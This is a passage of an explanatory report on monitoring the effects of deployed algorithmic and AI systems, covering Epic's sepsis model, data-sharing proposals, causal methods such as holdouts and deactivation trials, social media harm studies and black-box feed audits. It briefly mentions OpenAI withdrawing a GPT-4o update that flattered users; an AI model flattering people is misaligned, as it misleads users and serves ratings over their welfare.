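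Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which don't capture the condition in a way that matters to doctors. The objection is strong because a warning is useful only if it comes when a patient is falling ill, and billing codes are a poor guide to when that happened.

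Later studies of the same version found scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, so a good result in one hospital was weak evidence of how it would perform in another.

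Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version learns from local data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement on the 0.63 in Michigan. The improvement came after Epic changed the definition that the researchers had criticised, but the timing doesn't prove that their study prompted the change.

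The new version still raises many false alarms, which are hard to avoid when a condition is uncommon. If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others will produce 56 correct alarms and about 140 false ones.

The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several of Epic's prediction tools and found that they performed worse, and less consistently, than Epic's own figures suggested. Yet hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

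### What medicine has that AI lacks

Medicines, like AI systems, go on sale before anyone knows all their side effects, and countries have permanent systems to find the rest. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations of individual patients with data on the whole population. The agency can then add a warning to a drug's label or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market.

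| Monitoring of medicines | Monitoring of AI |
|---|---|
| Doctors see many patients and can report suspected reactions | Most users have no professional watching for harm, and may not know where to report it |
| The regulator collects data on how much people use a drug | Companies hold the usage data and publish little of it |
| A drug keeps the same ingredients from month to month | A developer can change a model overnight |
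| A harmful finding can lead to a warning or withdrawal | Practitioners at the NIST workshops asked who could act on a finding |

The most awkward of these differences is that the systems keep changing, so a study that takes a year may describe a version that no longer exists. Researchers can partly deal with this by recording which version each person used. Chatbots also have too many uses for anyone to list every side effect to look for, as a doctor might for a blood pressure drug.

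The medical system is also an imperfect model. Stein and colleagues call monitoring in other industries "at least partly effective", and cite evidence that studies paid for by drug companies can be of low quality. In hospitals, incident reporting works best when a report triggers a standard corrective step, which an AI incident database lacks if nobody has to act on its reports.

### Who holds which data

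Much of the data needed to track AI's effects already exists, but different organisations hold it. Suppose a chatbot that OpenAI built for an insurance company wrongly tells some customers that their policy doesn't cover a treatment. Neither OpenAI, the insurer nor the government could detect the harm from its own records alone. OpenAI may be able to see the conversations, but not whether anyone went without treatment. The insurer would see a fall in claims, but may take it for a saving. The government's health records might show that some people became sicker, but not that they had consulted a chatbot.

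| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, and conversations in its own apps | What users do afterwards, or how other companies' apps use the model |
| Host, which runs the model on its servers | How much each customer uses the model | Why they use it, and with what result |
| Deployer | Complaints, staff behaviour and business results | Problems at other deployers, and how the model works inside |
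| Government | Health, employment and tax records | Who used which system |

One company can play several of these roles. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and provides the app, so it sees far more of how its models are used than most companies do. By contrast, Mistral AI developed a model that Microsoft hosts, and other companies build applications on it. Each company expects confidentiality from its suppliers, and users expect it from all of them. Usage data can also reveal to competitors which markets are growing.

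Sometimes nobody has data on outcomes. Developers publish some models as *open-weight*, which means anyone can download them and run them on private machines, where they can't be monitored centrally. A participant in the NIST workshops pointed out that such models are also "impossible to retract". Even a careful employer may not know that its staff are using chatbots on their own phones.

### Joining the pieces

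Stein and colleagues want governments to bring these data together. They distinguish information on *integration* (which applications and industries use which models), *usage* (what people do with the applications), and *incidents and impacts*. They argue for linking the data to each other, and then to specific remedies.

Made-up numbers for hiring software show what the links add:

| Tool | Model it runs on | CVs screened | Complaints of discrimination | Complaints per 100,000 CVs |
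|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 2,000,000 | 300 | 15 |
| B | Y | 200,000 | 200 | 100 |
| C | Y | 100,000 | 90 | 90 |

Tool A looks worst when a regulator has only incident data. Usage data show that complaints about tools B and C are at least six times as frequent relative to use, and integration data show that B and C both run on model Y. The regulator would then know to examine model Y first.

Governments could ask companies for such figures or require them by law. Voluntary requests are quick and flexible, but the companies that respond may not be typical. Compulsory reporting covers every company, but it works only if officials know enough to ask for the right things. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with a short list that includes the number of users, use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, refused requests and closed accounts. Britain's statistics office already receives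 anonymised data from payment companies, and that arrangement could serve as a model.

Each way of tracking outcomes has a drawback. Companies that have to report misuse, for example, have a reason not to look too hard for it. Chat logs would be the most informative source but also the most private, and people who knowingly share their conversations may not be typical users. Someone also has to pay for analysts who don't depend on the industry.

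The proposal rests on comparisons with other industries, which offer mixed support. Accident investigation boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, which suggests that collecting data achieves little without the money and institutions to act on it. Counts of use by industry and purpose are probably the best place to start, because they contain no private conversations and would make it possible to convert incident totals into rates.

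Complaint rates can still mislead, since applicants screened by tools B and C might complain more because the employers using those tools tell rejected applicants how to appeal. To find out whether model Y is the cause, a regulator would need to know how many of the same applicants would have been rejected without it.

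## How can anyone tell whether the system caused the harm?

A system has caused a harm if the harm would not have happened, or would have been milder, without the system. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the system, or with a different version of it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the same person can't use a chatbot and go without it in the same month. Researchers have to estimate it from other people or other periods, and a count of incidents is not enough to do so.

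Suppose a crisis helpline takes 100 calls in January, 110 in February and 120 in March. A new chatbot comes out on 1 April, and the helpline takes 125 calls that month. Calls were already rising by 10 a month, and on that trend the helpline would have taken 130 in April, five more than it did. A newspaper might still blame the chatbot for the increase since March.

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend comparing outcomes with the earlier trend in this way, a method called *interrupted time series*. It can still mislead, because a trend can change for other reasons, such as a school holiday. Comparing the city with a similar one that has no chatbot would help. If calls in the second city rose in step with the first city's until March and then went from 120 to 135, the first city would probably also have had 135 calls without the chatbot, so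 the chatbot's estimated effect is 10 fewer calls. This method, *difference-in-differences*, assumes that calls in the two cities would have kept moving in parallel without the chatbot.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The best-known figures on chatbots and mental illness come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how many people active in a given week showed signs of three problems:

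| What the conversations contained | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

At the same rates, about 630,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would have possible psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would have possible suicidal plans.

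These are counts of people whose messages matched OpenAI's written criteria, and nobody diagnosed them. The categories overlap, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. The company also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. When a condition is this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as they did with Epic's sepsis model.

Even a perfect count of users planning suicide would not show whether ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk. Suppose the count is exactly 0.15% of users. If 0.12% of the same people would have been planning suicide without ChatGPT, it raised the risk by a quarter, but if 0.20% would have been, it lowered the risk by a quarter. Comparing users with the general population would not show this either, because people in crisis may turn to a chatbot when nobody else is awake.

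OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in such conversations by 65–80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies, although any two of them agreed on only 71–77% of their ratings. These results are fairly good evidence that the model's outputs improved, but OpenAI did not report what happened to the users afterwards.

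### Choosing at random who gets the system

The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without the system is to let chance decide who uses it. In a *randomised holdout*, a company keeps a random share of its users on an older version, or without a feature, for months. The two groups should start out alike in age, mood and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a large difference that appears later is probably an effect of the new version or feature.

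A holdout is useful only if the company measures the right outcome. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update compared two versions, but it measured ratings and usage rather than users' welfare. A company testing a chatbot might instead ask both groups about their sleep and friendships every month. When researchers rely on data a platform already records, Wilder and Zhou want them to explain how those data relate to people's welfare. They also recommend publishing the analysis plan in advance, so that nobody can search the results for a favorable number.

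A *staged rollout* is easier to arrange. The company releases the system to some regions before others, ideally in random order, and compares them with the regions still waiting. The comparison ends when the last region gets the system, so it can't detect harms that take years to develop. If a hospital or school can't limit a system to particular people, researchers have to randomise whole hospitals or schools.

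Sometimes events divide people into groups almost as well as a lottery would. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that students' mental health got worse when it arrived. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* that Facebook had no news feed at the time. Any harm it did then can't have come from a ranked feed.

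### Paying people to stop

Even when nearly everyone has a product, researchers can pay some people to give it up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Both groups had agreed to stop for money, so the main difference between them was how long they stopped.

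The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day break. People also met others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and worked about as long as before. The longer break had no significant effect on their emotional state or wider well-being. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and few of their conversations were about relationships. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant replaces small requests for help that also keep people in touch, such as asking a relative for a recipe. About 8% of those who took the long break said they had asked people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for.

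The size of the effect is uncertain. Before the final survey, 14% of the people assigned to the two-week break dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If those who left the one-day group were mostly busy and sociable, those who remained would look lonelier than the original group. The researchers adjusted for dropout and got similar results, but could adjust only for differences they had recorded. They also chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and when a study finds a much smaller effect than it was designed to detect, the estimate is often too high. The study excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out some of the most dependent users.

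Even so, the experiment provides a comparison missing from the OpenAI and MIT trial, in which every group had a chatbot. It is reasonable evidence that everyday use of assistants displaces some human contact.

### Harms too rare for an ordinary trial

A trial of 625 people can detect a modest change in loneliness, which everyone has to some degree. It can't detect a change in the rate of psychotic episodes or suicides. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

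n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who suffer the harm without the system, and p₂ is the share who suffer it with the system. The 1.96 comes from a 5% two-sided test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the system has no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of psychotic episodes from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 users, so that p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00015. The term in square brackets is about 0.00025, the squared difference is 0.0000000025, and n is about 784,000.

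| Cases per 10,000 without the system | Cases per 10,000 with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 7,700 |
| 1 | 2 | 235,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 784,000 |

With 784,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about 78 cases in one and 118 in the other. In a group of 306, as in the ChatGPT experiment, they would expect 0.03 cases, so they could learn nothing about the risk from finding none. Yet among 900 million users, the same increase would mean 45,000 extra cases.

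A company of OpenAI's size has enough users for such a test, since two groups of 784,000 are less than 0.2% of 900 million people. But it doesn't have the medical records it would need to count the cases. A *case-control study* is cheaper and may need only hundreds of people. It starts with people who have already suffered the harm and compares their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who haven't. Its weakness is that someone in the early stages of an illness may use a chatbot more because of the illness.

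### When everyone else keeps using it

Experiments on individuals have another blind spot, which a larger sample would not remove. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes a *local intervention*, in which one person quits and the people around them don't, from a *global intervention*, in which everyone quits. If Y is a person's depression score, then:

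- Local effect = Y(I quit, others stay) − Y(I stay, others stay)
- Global effect = Y(I quit, others quit) − Y(I stay, others stay)

Suppose a girl's score is 20 when everyone at her school uses Instagram, 19 if she alone quits, and 14 if the whole school quits. The local effect is −1 and the global effect is −6, but an ordinary trial would measure only the local effect. When she quits alone, her friends still show her posts, their low moods still affect her, and they still make plans in an app she no longer opens.

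The same problem arises in markets. If researchers switched off the pricing software at one randomly chosen shop, its rivals' software could still keep prices high. The shop might charge almost as much as before, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the software barely affects prices.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much other people's use matters. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, with real money at stake. For the last two questions, the students had to imagine that all participating students at their university would deactivate their accounts too. The researchers said they would carry this out if two-thirds of the university's students joined. These are the average answers from active users:

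| Who gives up the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, when the others are already giving it up | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone together, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user wanted money to quit the platform if others stayed, but would have paid to have everyone quit. Among TikTok users, 60% were willing to pay for this, as were 46% of Instagram users. In the economists' model, the cost of being left out is the difference between the table's first and last rows, which is $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. Users who wished the platform didn't exist gave fear of missing out as their most common reason for staying.

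When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps, students still wanted a good deal of money to agree to everyone losing the apps, so the main result probably doesn't reflect a general dislike of technology companies. But only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students thought the collective Instagram shutdown had about a 45% chance of happening. The amounts also measure students' preferences, not their mental health.

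Researchers can measure a global effect on health by randomising whole schools or towns in a *cluster-randomised trial*. Felton cites one by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani as suggestive evidence that quitting social media helps each person more when others quit too, although only about 33% of the other people in each cluster complied. This is probably the trial reported by SMRC (2026), an Indonesian polling company that worked with Princeton University. SMRC studied adults in 30 provincial capitals and concluded that quitting social media restores mental health.

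### Social media and teenagers' mental health

The dispute over whether social media has damaged teenagers' mental health involves these problems of scale and measurement. Rates of self-harm, suicide and reported depression among American teenagers have risen since about 2012. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt attribute much of this rise to smartphones and social media. Critics, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, say the measured effects are far too small to explain it.

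The critics' best evidence comes from deactivation experiments. Allcott and colleagues ran the largest, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, before the 2020 US election. They paid some people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and others for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes.

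Allcott and colleagues report that a different index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Taken at face value, the Facebook effect is about a sixth as large as that decline. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way, so the experiment is a weak test of the effects of less screen time.

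Felton argues that such trials can't refute Haidt's claim. They measure what happens when an adult quits for a few weeks while others stay, but the claim is about teenagers who join and stay for years alongside their friends. Someone who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may not lose the habit in three weeks. Felton thanks members of Haidt's lab for help with the paper, but does not endorse the claim as a whole. He mentions economic hardship as another plausible cause.

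The argument explains convincingly how trials could miss a large effect, but that is not evidence that the effect exists. The best evidence that it does is the natural experiment of Facebook's arrival at colleges, but that involved older students and a very different product. Allcott and colleagues also found signs of a larger Instagram effect in women aged 18–24, but they had not planned that analysis in advance. Their Facebook effect came mostly from people over 35, which fits less well with an argument about young people.

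An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If quitting Instagram improved the mood of one user in 20 by 0.8 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average effect would be 0.04 standard deviations. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi similarly says that a small number of people can't stop using social media despite serious impairment, but that "addiction" is the wrong word for the vast majority. She is quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion article written after US juries found against Meta and YouTube.

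Recent papers have not resolved the disagreement. Haidt and Zach Rausch argued in 2026 that critics are wrong to call the experimental effects small, and that the harm to girls is greater than the averages show. CSMaP's *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a trial planned for 23 countries with more than 8,000 people. The trial should show whether the effects vary between countries, but participants will be asked to reduce their social media use for only two weeks.

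New age limits may provide better evidence about the effects of widespread use. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025, and Indonesia began its own restrictions on 28 March 2026 (Putri, 2026, *Beyond the Ban*). If other people's use matters as much as Haidt's side believes, such laws should improve teenagers' mental health more than individual trials suggest. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because many teenagers may get round the rules, and those who obey them will still have older friends and siblings who use social media.

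### How much proof is enough?

How much proof is needed that a system caused harm depends on what the proof will be used for. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if the system is to blame. It is worth taking if the chance that the system is to blame is above 10%. If later evidence shows that the system wasn't to blame, the company can drop the precaution, having lost only the $1 million. OpenAI was right to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, without waiting for a trial of how flattery affected its users. A company that isn't sure can apply the precaution to a random half of its users to learn whether it works.

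Some precautions are less reversible than they look. If a social media ban deprives a teenager of a year of contact with friends online, repealing the ban won't restore that year. The severity of the possible harm also matters, and a smaller probability is enough to justify acting if the harm is death.

Penalizing a company requires stronger evidence, because it assigns blame and a mistaken penalty may discourage useful products. It can also depend on whether the system harmed a particular person, which even a perfect randomized trial can't show. Felton distinguishes the effects of a cause (how much a treatment changes survival on average) from the cause of an effect (whether one patient survived because of it). If a chatbot raises the rate of psychotic episodes from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 users without preventing any, it causes one in three of the episodes among its users, but a trial can't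 identify which ones.

That would be more than enough to justify a redesign. But in a lawsuit over one person's breakdown, the rate alone would imply that the chatbot probably wasn't responsible. Statistics alone could make the chatbot the probable cause only if it more than doubled the risk, so the court would need evidence about that person, such as their conversations with the chatbot and their medical history. A regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by penalising conduct it can prove directly, such as concealing holdout results that showed harm.

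## Does monitoring or regulating a system make it less effective?

Whether monitoring and regulation make an AI system less effective, as companies often object, depends on how one measures effectiveness, because engagement, profit, accuracy and benefit to users can move in different directions.

### Effective at what?

Suppose a video app can rank its feed in three ways, with these made-up results:

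| Ranking | Minutes per user per day | Yearly profit per user | User satisfaction (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $40 | 55 |
| B | 48 | $41 | 70 |
| C | 40 | $30 | 72 |

A company that wants to maximize viewing time will use A. If a rule forbids A, the company will switch to B. Viewing time will then fall by 4%, but users will be much happier, and profit will rise slightly because fewer of them will quit. A rule against C would change nothing, since the company wasn't using it. A rule against both A and B would cost the company a quarter of its profit, and users would be barely happier than with B.

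A system can also become more useful while becoming less accurate at its original task. Retraining the American hospital algorithm to predict illness made it slightly worse at identifying high-cost patients but much better at identifying sick ones.

Monitoring alone doesn't change what a system produces. It takes money and time and reduces privacy somewhat, but it can help people improve the system by exposing faults. Regulation restricts what the system may do, so it can lower the best result the system can achieve.

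### A rule about pairs of users

Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, work out this loss mathematically for one family of rules. Each rule has a *counterfactual form*: it lists pairs of inputs (x, x′) and requires the ranking algorithm to behave similarly for both inputs in each pair. An input is everything the platform knows about a user. One rule might require that adverts stay similar if only the user's sexual orientation changes. Another might require the platform to show left-leaning and right-leaning users similar medical advice about COVID-19.

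"Similar" is hard to define. Cen and Shah base their definition on what people do after reading. In their test, two hypothetical, identical people each see one of the two feeds and then make decisions, such as where to eat or whether to get vaccinated. The algorithm complies if nobody could confidently tell from these decisions that the inputs had differed. The auditor doesn't have to observe the decisions, because the inputs can affect them only through the feed. If the feeds are too alike to tell apart, the decisions will be too.

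The audit has five steps:

1. Choose a pair of inputs, which can describe invented users.
2. Have the platform run its algorithm on both, and collect m posts from each feed.
3. Summarise each feed with r numbers, such as the average political slant of its posts and how much they vary. Call these numbers θ for the first feed and θ′ for the second.
4. Calculate the distance D = (θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′).
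5. Fail the platform if D ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε).

I(θ) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely the numbers that describe a feed can be estimated from it. It is higher when the posts are more alike. In the last step, ε is the false-positive rate, the chance of failing a platform that treats the two users identically. χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) is a value from standard statistical tables.

This is a *black-box* audit, because the auditor sees only what goes into the algorithm and what comes out. The platform can keep its code secret and change it at any time.

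To estimate θ, Cen and Shah use the unbiased method with the least random error. They compare this method to the "most gullible user", who has no earlier opinions and believes whatever the feed implies. If even this user would form much the same beliefs from either feed, more stubborn users should too. The proof assumes that the algorithm draws posts independently of one another, and its guarantee becomes exact only as the number of posts grows very large.

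### When a rule costs nothing

Cen and Shah call whatever the platform wants to maximise its *reward*, R. It could be revenue, clicks, user satisfaction or a mixture. They define the cost of regulation as:

C = (the highest R among all possible feeds) − (the highest R among feeds that pass the audit)

The cost is zero whenever at least one of the best-scoring feeds passes.

Take the rule about medical advice. Each post has a slant, negative if it leans left and positive if it leans right, and the slants in each feed follow a normal distribution. Two numbers describe such a feed, its mean and its variance, so r = 2. With 50 posts per feed and a false-positive rate of 5%, the table value is 5.99 and the threshold is (2/50) × 5.99 ≈ 0.24. If both feeds have the same standard deviation σ, the distance simplifies to:

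D = (gap between the means)² / σ²

Suppose the platform earns most when the left-leaning user's feed averages −0.3 and the right-leaning user's averages +0.3, a gap of 0.6. Let its reward be 100 − 100 × (gap − 0.6)², which depends on the gap but not on how varied the posts are.

| Feeds | Gap | σ | D | Passes? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's first choice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | No | 100 |
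| Same means, more variety | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.16 | Yes | 100 |
| Closer means, same variety | 0.48 | 1 | 0.23 | Yes | 98.6 |

The platform can comply with the regulation and keep its full reward by mixing in more varied posts. Cen and Shah prove a more general version. It requires that the reward not depend on some feature of the feed, that changing this feature can make the Fisher information as small as necessary, and that the platform has a wide enough range of posts to choose from. They conclude that variety can bring the interests of platforms and regulators closer together.

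### How much does the result prove?

The proof holds under its assumptions, but the one about reward is demanding. A rule can change what a platform does without lowering its reward only if the platform has several options that score equally well. In the example, feeds with more and less variety earn the same reward because it doesn't depend on variety. On a feed ranked by predicted engagement, adding variety usually means replacing some of the top posts with ones that scored lower. Cen and Shah cite an experiment by Levy in which users responded well to mixed political viewpoints, so the loss of reward may be small, but there is little reason to expect it to be zero.

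Even without a tie, the loss can be small. Suppose each extra unit of σ lowers the platform's reward by 10 points. Raising σ from 1 to 1.5 would then lower the reward to 95, so the platform would do better to bring the means closer together, as in the last row of the table, which narrows the gap by 20% and lowers the reward by only 1.4 points. Small moves away from a platform's best point usually lower the reward very little, but the losses grow faster as the moves get larger. A moderate rule may therefore lower the reward only slightly, even if a strict one would lower it severely.

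A more serious problem is that the platform can comply with the rule by showing both users more extreme posts. In the second row, the means are as far apart as before. The extra variety does make the two feeds more alike in one respect, since the share of posts that lean right rises from 38% to 42% for the left-leaning user and falls from 62% to 58% for the right-leaning one. But the share of posts with a slant beyond −2 or +2 more than triples, from about 6% to 19%. If those are the posts with the wildest medical claims, both users see more of those claims because of how the platform complied.

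An auditor can make this harder by collecting more posts. With 500 posts from each feed, the threshold falls to 0.024, and the platform would need a σ of about 3.9 to keep its gap of 0.6, which would make the feed more erratic than most users would want. The auditor could also set a separate limit on extreme posts, but someone would then have to decide what counts as extreme, which the original rule avoids.

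### Comparing a feed with the user's own choices

*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) adapts the audit to a different rule. The audit compares the feed a platform selects for a user with a *baseline feed* of material the user has agreed to see, such as the latest posts from accounts they follow. The platform may add adverts and recommendations as long as the feed stays statistically close to the baseline. The auditor shuffles the two feeds, without knowing which is which, and calculates the distance between them twice, using the Fisher information of each feed in turn. The platform fails if either distance is above the threshold.

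Under this rule, regulators don't have to decide which posts are good or bad. But the paper acknowledges that if a person follows accounts promoting conspiracy theories, their baseline is full of conspiracy theories, and the audit would accept a feed that matches it.

Cen and colleagues again argue that, under certain conditions, a platform can comply without becoming less effective, but the argument is weaker here. Their proof adds variety to both feeds being compared, which makes sense when the platform controls both, but not when one is a baseline that depends on the user's choices. Suppose the baseline has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the platform wants a mean of 0.6. Measured with the baseline's Fisher information, the distance between the feeds is 0.36 if the platform matches the baseline's variety. If the platform raises its standard deviation to 1.5, the distance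 grows to 1.14, because it now includes the difference in variety.

The paper's simulations are more encouraging. With 30 posts per feed and a false-positive rate of 1%, a platform could move its average some way from the baseline and still pass most of the time. A slight increase in variety also improved its chances, probably because small samples give noisy estimates. The simulations therefore support the claim that the loss of effectiveness from regulation can be small, which is weaker than the claim that it can be zero.

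### Experiments with real feeds

Neither paper tested its audit on a real platform. The best evidence on how much such changes reduce a platform's effectiveness comes from experiments that gave people different feeds.

The simplest change to a ranked feed is to turn the ranking off. In an experiment by Guess and others during the 2020 US election, tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users agreed to take part, and some received a chronological feed for three months. Those given the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although uncivil posts became rarer on Facebook. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, did not change significantly. A rule that required chronological feeds could therefore greatly reduce engagement and do little about polarisation.

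Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its normal ranking around the election to reduce misinformation. The chronological feed was therefore compared with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, and might have done better against the ordinary one. This criticism mostly concerns what people saw. It casts less doubt on the finding that people use a chronological feed less.

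A more selective change seems to reduce effectiveness less. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension used a language model to check the posts in each feed for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and marked any political post with at least four of them. After three days without changes, the extension moved the marked posts far down some participants' feeds for a week, which cut those participants' exposure to the posts by 91%.

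These participants ended up feeling 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those with an unchanged feed. They also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Feelings towards the opposing party cooled by 2.5 degrees among participants who instead saw more of the marked posts.

Engagement did not change significantly, but that is weaker evidence of a free improvement than it sounds:

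| Engagement | Unchanged feed | Fewer hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% |
| Posts reshared | 0.74% | 0.46% |

Every figure was lower with the cleaner feed. The rate of likes fell by a sixth, which would matter to a platform, but the experiment was too small to tell whether these differences were real. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might find an effect, though they expect it to be small. The paper later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The Decoder reports that people spent less time on X in an experiment of this kind.

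The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. It assigned 9,386 people to an unchanged feed or to one of five alternative rankings. Two alternatives moved posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning higher in the feed, and one of these also moved posts with insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. The fourth added posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

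Averaged over the five rankings, the results were:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings towards one's own party and the other (100-point scale) | 1.5 points smaller |
| Active time on Facebook | 22 seconds a day less |
| Active time on Reddit | 12 seconds a day less |
| Active time on X | 19 seconds a day more |
| Users' reported experiences | Slightly worse |
| Well-being, news knowledge and empathy for the other side | No significant change |

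The paper's subtitle says polarisation can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement". That is fair for X but overstated for Facebook and Reddit, where engagement fell slightly. The slightly worse user experiences are a more awkward finding, because they are evidence against the idea that a healthier feed must also be more pleasant. The benefits were small too. The polarisation index fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and only two of the five rankings reduced it significantly on their own.

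Stray and colleagues expect that the benefits would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and writers had no reason to adapt to it. This is plausible, since publishers adapted to Facebook's 2018 formula. But writers would also learn to imitate whatever the new formula rewarded, and the effect on engagement could grow along with the benefits.

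### Short-term losses and long-term gains

Most experiments end before users have fully adjusted, which can make a change look more harmful than it is. Meta's data analysts describe an example in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022). When Facebook sent people fewer notifications, they visited less at first, and a company that judged the change after two weeks would have cancelled it. In the long run, though, people used the app more and were more satisfied with it.

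*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports a similar finding at Google. People who see poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general, so showing more of them raises revenue at first but lowers it later. Google used this research to halve the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

These companies chose changes they hoped would succeed, and they have more reason to publish successes than failures. The tests show that a short-term fall in engagement can reverse, but not how often a fall caused by regulation would reverse. A year-long randomised holdout could help measure this.

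### False alarms, delay and privacy

Every check sometimes stops something harmless. If an auditor applied Cen and Shah's test to 100 pairs of users, with a false-positive rate of 5% for each pair, a platform that treats everyone identically would still fail about five of the tests on average. If a single failure meant failing the whole audit, and the tests were independent, that platform would pass only 0.6% of the time.

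The auditor can lower the false-positive rate for each pair to 0.05%, so that the whole audit wrongly fails an innocent platform at most 5% of the time. But this raises the threshold from 0.24 to 0.61, so the platform's original feeds, with a distance of 0.36, would pass. Cen and Shah suggest tolerating a few failures instead. With a fixed number of posts, an auditor who accuses fewer innocent platforms will miss more guilty ones, and can reduce both errors only by collecting more data.

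Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, add that the most gullible user may be far more gullible than any real person. An audit designed around that user would then report violations that affect nobody. They propose measuring the average influence on many users instead. That would reduce false alarms, but an average can hide serious harm to a minority, which is why Cen and Shah chose to test individual pairs.

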